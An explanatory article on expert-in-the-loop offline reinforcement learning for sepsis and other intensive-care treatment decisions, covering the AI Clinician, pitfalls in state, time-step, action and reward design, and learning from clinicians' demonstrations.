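# Expert-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for clinical treatment decisions, and how it fails

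## How a treatment policy is learned from past patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the results of many earlier decisions to learn which decision to make next. Researchers have applied it to hospital records to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, insulin doses, and ventilator settings. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment. In an expert-in-the-loop design, clinicians shape, correct, evaluate or approve the policy so that it does not depend on the records alone.

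Sepsis became the field's standard test case. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) attributes this to the sequence of high-stakes choices involved in treating sepsis and to the large collections of intensive-care records that already exist.

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a faulty response to infection. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimates that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths that year. Under the criteria in *Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock*, a patient has septic shock, the most dangerous form, if despite adequate fluid she needs a vasopressor to keep her mean arterial pressure at 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg)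 and her blood lactate stays above 2 mmol/L. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen. In some intensive care populations, more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die.

In shock, the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. While antibiotics treat the infection, clinicians keep blood flowing mainly with intravenous fluid, which refills the vessels, and vasopressors, usually norepinephrine first, which narrow them. Too much fluid can prolong the time on a ventilator, worsen kidney injury and raise mortality, while too much vasopressor can disturb the heart's rhythm or severely reduce blood flow to the fingers. The two treatments partly substitute for each other, since a patient who gets norepinephrine early may need less fluid.

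The right balance changes as the illness does. A litre of fluid that helps a patient at noon may overload the lungs with fluid if given at four o'clock. Capillary refill time, which is how fast colour returns to a fingertip after it is pressed, can change within ten minutes of a treatment, and clinicians may repeat a lactate test every two hours.

Guidelines settle less about giving fluids and vasopressors than an outsider might expect. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international guideline, suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. They found no prospective trial that compared different starting volumes. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-sponsored that guideline, had suggested *up to* 30 mL/kg in its own, making the same figure a maximum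 rather than a minimum. Prescott and colleagues also suggest giving fluid first and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, based on evidence that they grade as very low in certainty. Most of these recommendations are conditional, meaning that most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not.

If a patient is still unstable after the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) allow "either a liberal or a restrictive" fluid strategy. This is based on four randomised trials with 3,320 patients, in which the risk of death was the same under both strategies (risk ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.91 to 1.10). Panel members who add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, also differ on when to do so. They add it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, but the middle half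 of their answers ranges from 0.2 to 0.5.

A risk ratio of 1.00 has two possible explanations. Some patients may do better with more fluid and others with less, so that the differences cancel out. If so, a system that could tell these patients apart would save lives. Or the amount of fluid may matter little within the range that the trials covered. Research on learned sepsis policies depends on the first explanation being right. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) started from the premise that patients respond very differently and that no universally agreed treatment exists.

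### One patient, three decisions

*Reinforcement Learning in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* (Liu, Qiao and Altinel, 2021) describes the parts of a reinforcement learning system in clinical terms. The state summarizes the patient's condition at one moment: vital signs, laboratory results, age and current drugs. The action is the treatment given at that moment. The reward is a number that scores what follows, and the program searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

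In this invented example, a 70 kg woman has pneumonia, and her clinicians review her treatment every four hours. To keep the arithmetic short, her record ends after three decisions.

| Hour | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pressure 56 mmHg, lactate 4.6 mmol/L | 2 litres of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4 | Pressure 60, lactate 3.9, needs more oxygen | Little fluid, low-dose norepinephrine | 0 |
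| 8 | Pressure 67, lactate 2.3, oxygen need steady | Little fluid, same norepinephrine | +100: alive at 90 days |

Thousands of such records together show the behaviour policy, the pattern of treatment that clinicians actually followed. What no record shows is which of the three decisions earned the +100. Reinforcement learning handles this through the action value, written Q(s,a): the total future reward to expect after giving treatment a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, action values obey one rule:

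Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum runs over every treatment a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The value of a treatment is therefore its immediate reward plus the slightly reduced value of the best treatment available next.

The calculation works backwards from the outcome. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients who had her hour-8 state and treatment were alive three months later. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average is 80, and if no other treatment does better in that state, the state's value is 80. Suppose also that norepinephrine at hour 4 brings three quarters of patients to that state and the rest to a worse one, with a value of 20. The average is 65, and multiplying by γ, here 0.99, gives norepinephrine an action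 value of 64.35. If a second large dose of fluid splits patients evenly between the same two states, its value is 49.5, so the policy picks norepinephrine. If two litres of fluid at hour 0 reliably lead to the hour-4 state, their value is 0.99 times 64.35, or about 63.7.

The short form of the equation doesn't show the averaging over possible next states. Some programs calculate this average directly by counting how often each treatment led to each state. Others go through the records one transition at a time and move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

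Taking the maximum is what separates this method from a tally of how past patients fared. The program credits the fluid given at hour 0 with the estimated value of the best choice at hour 4, even when the patient's clinicians chose something else at that point. It can therefore combine the good opening of one patient's care with the good continuation of another's, producing a course of treatment that nobody in the records received from start to finish. In principle, this lets it learn better care than it was shown. However, the maximum also spreads an inflated value, perhaps from a handful of lucky patients, to every earlier step that leads to it.

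### Learning without trying

In textbook reinforcement learning, a program learns by experimenting. Liu and colleagues give the classic example of a pole hinged to a cart, where the program pushes the cart left or right and starts again each time the pole falls, until it has learned to keep the pole upright. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes such real-time exploration in intensive care as neither feasible nor ethical. Outside a specially designed adaptive trial, the program must instead learn from a fixed set of stored records, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

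Offline learning avoids experimenting on patients, but the program then cannot test a wrong estimate of a treatment's value. On the cart, an overrated push soon fails and the program lowers its value, but in a fixed dataset an overrated treatment keeps its value if few patients received it. Liu and colleagues give the example of severe hyponatraemia, a dangerous shortage of sodium in the blood, which physicians always treat with concentrated sodium. The records therefore contain no untreated patients who did badly, so a program might recommend no treatment. The data's support is the set of treatments that occur often enough to learn from. Even within the support, clinicians chose treatments for reasons the records only partly capture, and they treated the sickest patients differently from the rest.

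### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician set the pattern for this field. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, from a database that Philips maintains.

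For each patient, the team took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, cut it into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks by similarity into 750 groups, which served as the states, and two further states stood for death and discharge. The actions were combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The team divided the fluid given in each block into five levels, from none to more than 530 mL, and the highest vasopressor dose into another five, from none to more than 0.45 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent, which gave 25 possible treatments. The only reward came at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor, γ, was 0.99. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*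 that the average record ran to about 14 blocks, so the final reward still counted for roughly 87 per cent of its full value at the first decision.

The team used 80 per cent of the Boston admissions for learning. They counted how often each treatment in each state led to each other state, and dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. The program started with a random policy. It computed the policy's values, switched every state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeated these two steps until the policy stopped changing. To score the clinicians, the team used the value of the treatment the patient actually received next instead of the maximum value. They built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value in the remaining 20 per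 cent of admissions.

In the Philips records, where hospital deaths had to be used in place of deaths within 90 days, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on the scale from −100 to +100. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients had received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given them 30 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest when the doses given matched the recommended ones, and it rose as the difference grew. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the system's chosen treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians.

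No patient had been treated on the system's advice. The 84.5 is an off-policy estimate, calculated from the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. The link between matching doses and survival might exist only because patients with a straightforward illness are both easier to agree about and more likely to live. These qualifications were lost as the result was repeated. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* described a system that had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That total includes the test set; the policy came from 13,666 admissions at one hospital. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) repeats an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13 per cent to around 5. Komorowski and colleagues, who made the system, were more careful. Replying in 2019 to critics of its recommendations,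 they described it as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Later studies still use this design, despite the argument about its results. *medR* (2026) still learns fluid and vasopressor doses from the period between 24 hours before diagnosis and 48 hours after it, now with 7,501 patients from a newer release of the Boston database. Kumar and colleagues keep the four-hour blocks but cut the 25 actions to four (nothing, fluid, vasopressor or both) and add small rewards for safe blood pressure, oxygen and lactate. The design is hard to use outside intensive care, though. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) cites a study of whether the AI Clinician could be used in emergency departments, where under 1 per cent of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

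### Where clinicians enter

Clinicians can act on a policy at five points. The first comes before any learning, when someone has to decide which patients to include, what information the program receives, which treatments it may choose and what counts as success. The AI Clinician's developers, for example, excluded patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn as futile. In those patients' records, the vasopressor stops and death follows. The program would have treated the withdrawal as an attempt to prolong life, even though the doctors were no longer trying to do that.

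Every stored record is also a kind of demonstration by clinicians. A designer can give these demonstrations more weight than the AI Clinician did by keeping the policy close to usual practice. Kumar and colleagues do this with a second model that imitates clinicians' choices. This model overrides the learned policy when its prediction is confident enough.

In rating, a clinician compares two courses of treatment and picks the better one, instead of demonstrating what to do. The program turns many such preferences into a reward. This reward can capture differences that 90-day survival misses, such as whether a patient goes home well or on dialysis.

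The main weakness of offline learning is that the records don't show what untried treatments would have done. Labelling these treatments addresses this gap with clinicians' estimates. For a patient who received fluid, a clinician estimates what norepinephrine would have done, and the estimate is added to the data alongside the real outcomes. The labels help only to the extent that the estimates are right.

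The last step is approval, in which a clinician at the bedside sees the recommendation and accepts, changes or refuses it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* studied this step by showing intensive care clinicians a tool based on the AI Clinician. Some systems don't include approval, either because the policy only generates hypotheses for researchers or because it controls a device directly, with nobody approving each dose. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence.

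## Defining the patient's state, the time step, the treatment and the reward

Before training, designers turn each hospital record into rows like those in the table above. They have to decide what the state contains, how much time a row covers, which treatments count as different and what earns a reward. Mistakes here are hard to find later, because designers usually train and test the policy on rows prepared in the same way. Clinicians can catch many of these mistakes by comparing the rows with the original charts, even if they don't know any machine learning.

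### What the state contains

The equation for action values assumes the Markov property, which means that the state holds everything in the patient's history that helps predict what happens next. If the state leaves out something important, the program lumps together patients who need different care.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the patient's state with a typical list of 48 variables. These include 24 laboratory results, 11 vital signs and related measures, and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. The list omits the patient's current vasopressor dose. A blood pressure of 68 mmHg is reassuring in a patient without a vasopressor but not in one on a high dose of norepinephrine. Only the SOFA score, which rises with the vasopressor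 dose, partly distinguishes these two patients.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) feed all of a patient's earlier measurements and treatments into a neural network, which learns to compress them into 128 numbers by reconstructing the current measurements and predicting the next ones. This captures more of the history, but clinicians can't interpret the 128 numbers. The AI Clinician's states, which are 750 groups of similar patients, are easier to inspect. Its developers compared diagnosis codes across the groups to see whether the groups reflected patients' medical history, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) describe in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. More groups would have separated patients more finely, but left fewer records in each.

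When a measurement is missing, Tan and colleagues carry the last value forward and also include the time since staff measured it. Without that time, a lactate result from ten hours ago looks the same as a new one.

### When the state is measured

Most designers cut the record into windows, average the measurements in each window and total the treatments. If they pair the average with the treatment from the same window, the average includes some measurements taken after the treatment began.

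Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at 08:00 and a nurse starts norepinephrine at 08:30. The pressure climbs to about 70 and stays there, so the average from 08:00 to 12:00 is 68. The program's data then show norepinephrine given to a patient with a pressure of 68, although the clinicians saw a pressure of 55. This error is called temporal misalignment. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Parbhoo and Wiens, 2026) found it in most papers on learned sepsis policies.

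It can do more than blur the picture. In this invented set of 300 patients, those who start at 55 are alike except for their treatment, and norepinephrine helps them:

| Pressure before treatment | Treatment and response | Average over the window | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Norepinephrine, pressure rises | 68 | 80 | 60 |
| 55 | Norepinephrine, no response | 55 | 20 | 4 |
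| 55 | None | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| 68 | None | 68 | 100 | 90 |

Among patients whose pressure started at 55, 64 per cent survived with norepinephrine and 50 per cent without it. A program that sorts patients by their average pressure over the window gets the opposite result. At an average of 68, 75 per cent survived with the drug and 90 per cent without it. At an average of 55, 20 per cent survived with the drug and 50 per cent without it. The learned policy therefore never gives norepinephrine. Because the average depends on whether the drug worked, the program compares the drug's successes with untreated patients whose pressure was never low, and its failures with all the untreated patients whose pressure was low.

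Test data prepared in the same way would support this policy. They contain 180 patients with an average of 68, of whom an estimated 90 per cent would survive without the drug, and 120 with an average of 55, of whom an estimated 50 per cent would. Estimated survival is therefore 74 per cent under the new policy, against 68 per cent under the clinicians. But if a hospital withheld norepinephrine from all 300 patients, only 63 per cent would survive. Even under the best policy, which gives the drug to everyone who starts at 55, 73 per cent would survive, so the estimate is higher than any policy could achieve. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

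Pairing the state from one window with the treatment in the next fixes this problem, because no measurement in the state can then reflect the treatment. Sun and Tang use a state that summarises the record up to the end of one window, and their action is whatever clinicians gave in the window after it. In the example, the state from 04:00 to 08:00 goes with the norepinephrine started at 08:30.

However, the repaired state can be out of date. If the patient's pressure was 70 until 07:50 and then fell to 55, the average from 04:00 to 08:00 is 69, and the data again show norepinephrine given to a patient who hardly seems to need it. Using the last reading before 08:00 instead of the average would fix this case, but not one in which the pressure fell at 09:00 and treatment began at 09:10. In that case, the low reading would fall in the same window as the drug, and the program would treat it as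 a result of the drug rather than the reason the drug was given.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens in real records. Among 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they found 39,342 occasions on which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 on which staff cut or stopped insulin after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. With the repaired pairing, the apparent order was reversed for more than 70 per cent of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. This happens because the delays are short. A 14-minute gap fits inside a single one-hour window about three times in four, and inside a four-hour window more than nine times in ten.

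A clinician can check for both errors by comparing a few patients' charts with the rows the program receives. For each treatment, she can ask whether every measurement in the state existed when someone ordered the treatment, and whether the state includes the measurement that prompted the order. The original misalignment lets in measurements that didn't exist yet, and the repaired version often leaves out the one that prompted the order.

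### How long a step lasts

Shorter windows reduce both problems, but most designers have kept the AI Clinician's four-hour window. Sun and Tang list 13 earlier sepsis papers. Ten used only four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps, and one tried both. In that last paper, the shorter step changed the learned policy considerably.

Four hours is a long step when a nurse can change a norepinephrine infusion within minutes, and several changes in one window become a single action. Averaging also hides extremes. A dangerously low glucose of 3 mmol/L and a later reading of 9 average to a normal 6. But a shorter step means more decisions per patient, which gives the learned policy more chances to differ from what clinicians did. Fewer records then resemble the new policy closely enough for us to estimate how well it would work.

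Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They trained policies at each length, then tested them on records cut at all four lengths, translating the doses where the lengths differed. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the clinicians scored 94.09. In their more stable set-up, tested on one-hour records, the one-hour policy scored 95.8, the two-hour policy 96.3 and the eight-hour policy 93.3. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but its estimate was based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. On four-hour records, the one-, two- and four-hour policies all scored about 94.9.

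Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence is thin. The 95 per cent interval for the two-hour policy on one-hour records (94.1 to 98.0) overlaps the eight-hour policy's (91.6 to 96.4), and the ranking changed when they estimated the clinicians' behaviour with a neural network during training instead. The comparison does show that four hours has no special merit as the default, but it can't show which step is best for patients, because every score is an estimate from old records.

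Researchers can answer that question with a simulator, by letting the policy treat virtual patients and measuring the outcomes. Frost and colleagues used a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal testing. They changed it so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours, and trained a competent but imperfect policy to stand in for the clinician. They made several versions of a dataset from this policy's decisions: one with the original timing, one filled in to show a decision every ten minutes, and others averaged into two-hour or four-hour windows. They then trained three offline learning methods on each version and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients held out of training.

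All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60 per cent worse than those trained on the original timing. With the original timing, the two methods that aim to improve on past treatment rather than copy it clearly beat the clinician. When Frost and colleagues estimated the policies' value from the averaged records, as most researchers would have to, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual results.

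An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), proposes three mechanisms. Averaging creates courses of treatment that no patient had, such as a slow rise in insulin where the real record has a short burst. Fixed steps also train the program as if its next decision will always come on schedule. A program trained on ten-minute steps may choose a dose that is safe for ten minutes, and the patient may receive it for two hours. Finally, errors add up, because splitting one two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives the program twelve chances to push the patient into a condition that the records barely cover.

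The 60 per cent figure may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulator also tracks only a few variables, so averaging may lose more information there than it would in a full hospital record. But 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had forced their records into regular time steps, and 45 had tested their policies only on past data.

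The alternative is to keep the real times. In what is called a semi-Markov model, the discount depends on how long each decision lasted:

Q(s,a) = r + γ^Δt max Q(s′,a′)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the sum of the rewards earned in between. With γ at 0.99 per hour, a half-hour gap multiplies the next state's value by 0.995, and a six-hour gap multiplies it by 0.94. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* describes how to add this to nearly any offline method that learns action values. Only one of the 50 studies modelled irregular decision times explicitly. Charts record dose changes better than decisions to leave the dose alone, which makes this harder in practice. If a nurse looks at the monitor at 10:00 and changes nothing, the chart may have no record of that decision.

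### Which treatments count as the same

The program can only compare treatments that its designers have put in separate levels. The AI Clinician's highest fluid level began at 530 mL in four hours, so 600 mL and three litres counted as the same treatment. Sun and Tang use clinical boundaries instead, and their top level begins at two litres for a four-hour step. Tan and colleagues set the boundaries so that each level holds a similar share of the recorded doses. This gives the program enough examples of every level, but makes the boundaries depend on one hospital's dosing habits.

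Summarising a dose also loses information. Sun and Tang add up the fluid in each window but take the highest vasopressor dose, so ten minutes at a high dose looks the same as several hours. Tan and colleagues convert five vasopressors, including norepinephrine and vasopressin, into a single norepinephrine-equivalent dose. A clinician can't use the resulting policy to decide when to add vasopressin, because vasopressin isn't a separate treatment option in it.

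Some newer systems drop the levels and choose a dose on a continuous scale, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This avoids treating 600 mL and three litres as the same dose, but it also lets the program choose doses that the data don't cover. Riachi and colleagues similarly point out that each added kind of treatment needs more data, which is why most sepsis systems leave out antibiotics and ventilation.

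A clinician can check the action space by asking what she would do differently for two recommendations that the program treats as distinct. She can also ask whether any one recommendation covers treatments she considers clearly different.

### What the reward counts

A reward based on death alone is simple and hard to get wrong, but it ignores how well survivors recover. It is also given only once per patient, so learning which decisions mattered takes many records.

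Raghu and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards along the way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), and later systems copied their formula:

r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −1 and 1 before weighting, however large the change. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives the weights as −0.025, −0.125 and −2. They are negative because higher SOFA scores and lactate levels are worse. At the end of the stay, the reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

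In the earlier pneumonia example, the woman's lactate fell from 4.6 to 3.9 mmol/L in the first four hours. This adds 2 × tanh(0.7), or about 1.2, to the reward, while a one-point fall in SOFA adds 0.125. A modest fall in lactate therefore counts as much as a fall of nearly ten points in SOFA, a 24-point scale of organ failure. A clinician would be unlikely to accept that weighting if it were explained in those terms. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose different weights after trying several, and there the same fall in lactate is worth 1.2 SOFA points. In *medDreamer* (2025), clinicians set the weights, so the people making the judgement can at least defend it.

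Both measures are proxies. Designers use them because they usually change with the patient's health, but they can also change when her health does not. The original SOFA score gives one point for a mean arterial pressure below 70 and three for a low dose of norepinephrine. When the woman's clinicians started norepinephrine at hour 4, this part of her score rose by two points, and the reward counted their treatment as a deterioration. Stopping the drug would improve the score at once, whether or not she was ready to come off it. Epinephrine also raises lactate, partly by speeding up metabolism, so stopping it can lower lactate without bringing more oxygen to the tissues.

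The tanh function creates another gap. Raghu and colleagues added it so that a large swing in lactate wouldn't outweigh survival, but it limits the penalty for a sudden rise more than the reward for a slow fall. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 8 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next six. The jump subtracts 2.0 points, and each fall adds 1.52, for a total of 9.1. Lactate is back at 2, but the total reward, ignoring the discount, has risen by 7.1 points. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so this gain would offset about 24 extra deaths per 100 patients. The program would favour any treatment that tended to produce this cycle over one that kept lactate steady at 2.

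There is a known way to add intermediate rewards without opening this gap, which Riachi and colleagues describe. The designer picks a function Φ that scores how good a state is, for example minus the estimated risk of death, and adds this to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole stay, the intermediate values of Φ cancel and only the first and last remain. If the designer sets Φ to zero at discharge and death, every policy starting from the same state gets the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the same. If Φ is minus lactate and there is no discount, the jump from 2 to 8 subtracts 6 points and the recovery adds 6 back. Riachi and colleagues point out that the widely copied SOFA-lactate reward does not have this form. A bonus that does have it can help the program learn faster, but it cannot make the policy take dialysis or length of stay into account if the final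 reward counts only survival.

The choice of treatments also matters. Riachi and colleagues discuss a system that decided only when to order blood tests but lost reward when a patient's SOFA score rose. Clinicians test the sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores stay high, so frequent testing looked harmful in the records. The researchers also warn that a system allowed to order tests might avoid them, because a worsening result lowers the reward and a missing result does not. If designers fill in missing results with the last measured value, a patient with no new lactate test appears to have unchanged lactate.

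It is not clear that the added measures help much. Tan and colleagues compared three rewards on the same records: death alone, the SOFA-lactate formula, and one built on the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a bedside score based mainly on vital signs. They calculated each patient's total reward and its correlation with what happened to the patient:

| Reward | Hospital death | Days without organ support in the first week |
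|---|---|---|
| Death alone | −0.64 | 0.38 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 |

All three rewards include survival, so some correlation with death is built in. The last column is more informative. There, the rewards with intermediate measures did worse than death alone at identifying patients who needed less organ support. These rewards might still speed up learning, which the correlations don't measure. A fourth reward, which Tan and colleagues derived from preferences inferred from discharge summaries, reached 0.48.

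Other papers use the same measurements differently. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) treats lactate as a safety limit. The policy should keep it below 8.5 mmol/L but gets no reward for lowering it further, so it has no incentive to chase small improvements. However, 8.5 is more than four times the threshold for septic shock, so the limit matters only when a patient is already in grave danger. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) keeps the SOFA-lactate formula and adds a penalty of 10 points for breaking sepsis guidelines, compared with 15 for a death. This discourages implausible treatment, but it also discourages the program from finding cases where the guidelines are wrong.

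Clinicians can test a reward before anyone trains a policy on it. They rank a dozen real courses of illness from best to worst, the designer ranks the same dozen by total reward, and together they review every pair they ordered differently. The dozen should include a patient who recovered slowly on a high dose of vasopressor and one whose lactate improved shortly before death, because the formula above is most likely to misrank these cases.

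## Building clinicians' demonstrations, preferences and corrections into the policy

Clinicians can check a reward that designers wrote by ranking a dozen courses of illness, but they can also shape the policy more directly. Some programs learn from treatments clinicians have already given, which takes no extra work from them. The most demanding methods require clinicians to answer questions about individual patients while the program is learning.

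A recorded treatment shows a clinician's habit, a comparison between two patients shows her stated preference, and a label for an untried treatment is her prediction of its outcome. All three can be misleading guides to what helps the patient, for different reasons.

### Copying what clinicians did

Behaviour cloning treats the recorded treatments as correct answers and trains the program to predict, from each state, the treatment that the clinician gave. If π(a|s) is the probability that the program assigns to treatment a in state s, training maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded decisions. This sum does not include a reward, so a treatment that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery.

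At hour 4 of the pneumonia example, norepinephrine had an action value of 64.35 and a second large dose of fluid had 49.5. If clinicians gave fluid to 60 of every 100 patients in that state and norepinephrine to the other 40, their average value would be 55.4, and a clone that copied these proportions would score the same. A clone that always recommended the most common treatment would do worse than the clinicians it learned from, because it would give everyone fluid and score 49.5.

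Common clinical practice can be wrong on a large scale. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) cites physicians' estimate that about a fifth of medical care in the United States is unnecessary. It also cites a study in which septic patients who received needlessly broad antibiotics had 22 per cent higher mortality. A policy cloned from clinicians' decisions would learn these habits along with the good ones.

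Cloning can also lose some of the doctors' skill. Perhaps the 40 patients got norepinephrine because a doctor heard fluid in their lungs, but nobody recorded it. A clone that follows the majority can't tell these patients from the other 60, so it gives them the IV fluid their doctors deliberately withheld.

If a clone departs from what clinicians would have done at 5 per cent of decisions, it will do so at least once for about half of patients over the 14 blocks of an average AI Clinician record. Each departure may put the patient in a condition that good clinicians rarely allow, so the clone has few examples to copy.

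Researchers mostly use cloning as a baseline, and other methods tend to beat it. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested policies for ventilator settings on the Boston records and found that a decision-tree policy did better than a clone at raising blood oxygen while avoiding the aggressive settings that injure lungs. In *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery*, a learned policy for anaesthesia had a higher estimated return than either a clone or the clinicians. Both results are estimates from past records.

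Cloning requires no time from clinicians, and a clone is useful as part of other systems. Kumar and colleagues' system uses a clone to override the learned policy, and several offline methods use one to keep the policy near the data.

High agreement with clinicians is weak evidence that a clone works. Suppose the state includes the current norepinephrine dose and clinicians leave that dose alone in 90 per cent of windows. A program that always repeats the last dose agrees with them 90 per cent of the time but fails whenever the dose needs to change. Designers can detect this by measuring agreement only in the windows where a clinician changed the treatment.

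### Inferring the goal behind the treatment

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from recorded treatments, but it infers the reward that would make those treatments sensible choices. Designers then train a policy on that reward. If clinicians pursue a good goal but sometimes miss it, the policy could serve that goal more consistently.

A common version assumes that clinicians choose a treatment with probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the treatment's action value, so they usually pick the better one. With the 60 to 40 split above, fluid's action value must exceed norepinephrine's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The program searches for a reward that produces the gaps implied by clinicians' choices across all states.

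The size of the gap reflects how often clinicians chose fluid, not how patients fared. Clinicians may also have chosen fluid for reasons unrelated to their goals. If a unit delays norepinephrine because it has too few staff to place central lines, the program will infer that the unit's clinicians value low vasopressor doses. Tan and colleagues similarly object that the method assumes clinicians' choices are close to optimal, even though expertise, hospital protocols and patients all vary.

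Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, applied the method to 14,012 patients from the Boston database, in one-hour steps. They did not let the program invent a reward from nothing. Instead, they supplied a list of indicators, and the program learned the weights W:

r = Σ W × tanh(change in indicator)

Some of the indicators came from the definitions of sepsis and septic shock: SOFA, its quick bedside version, mean arterial pressure and lactate. Two more, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the prothrombin time (how long blood plasma takes to clot), came from a decision tree that looked for the measurements most closely linked to death.

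Yu and Huang trained policies on seven combinations of these indicators and estimated the mortality under each. Mortality among the clinicians' patients was 14.5 per cent. The estimate was 17.2 per cent for the policy using only blood pressure and lactate, 14.7 per cent for the one using only oxygen pressure and clotting time, and 11.3 per cent for the one using all four.

Yu and Huang estimated the 11.3 per cent mortality from a curve, not from a count of deaths under the new policy. They first calculated action values for the treatments that clinicians had given and plotted them against the share of patients who died, which was lower at higher values. They then estimated the new policy's value and read the matching mortality off the curve. This assumes that the curve still holds when the treatment changes. But patients who were never very ill have high values and low mortality whatever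 their treatment, so the curve partly reflects how sick patients were. The quoted margin of ±0.4 points does not include this error.

The indicators need the same scrutiny, because a measurement that predicts death isn't necessarily a good target for treatment. Large volumes of fluid dilute the blood's clotting factors and lengthen the prothrombin time, so a reward for faster clotting may penalise giving fluid even when the patient needs it. Yu and Huang's policies recommended about 40 per cent less fluid than clinicians gave, though this may have had other causes.

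They also recommended 35 per cent less vasopressor. The AI Clinician's developers used the same Boston database, but their policy favoured more vasopressor. Both teams estimated that their policy would do better than clinicians, although the two policies disagree on one of the two treatments.

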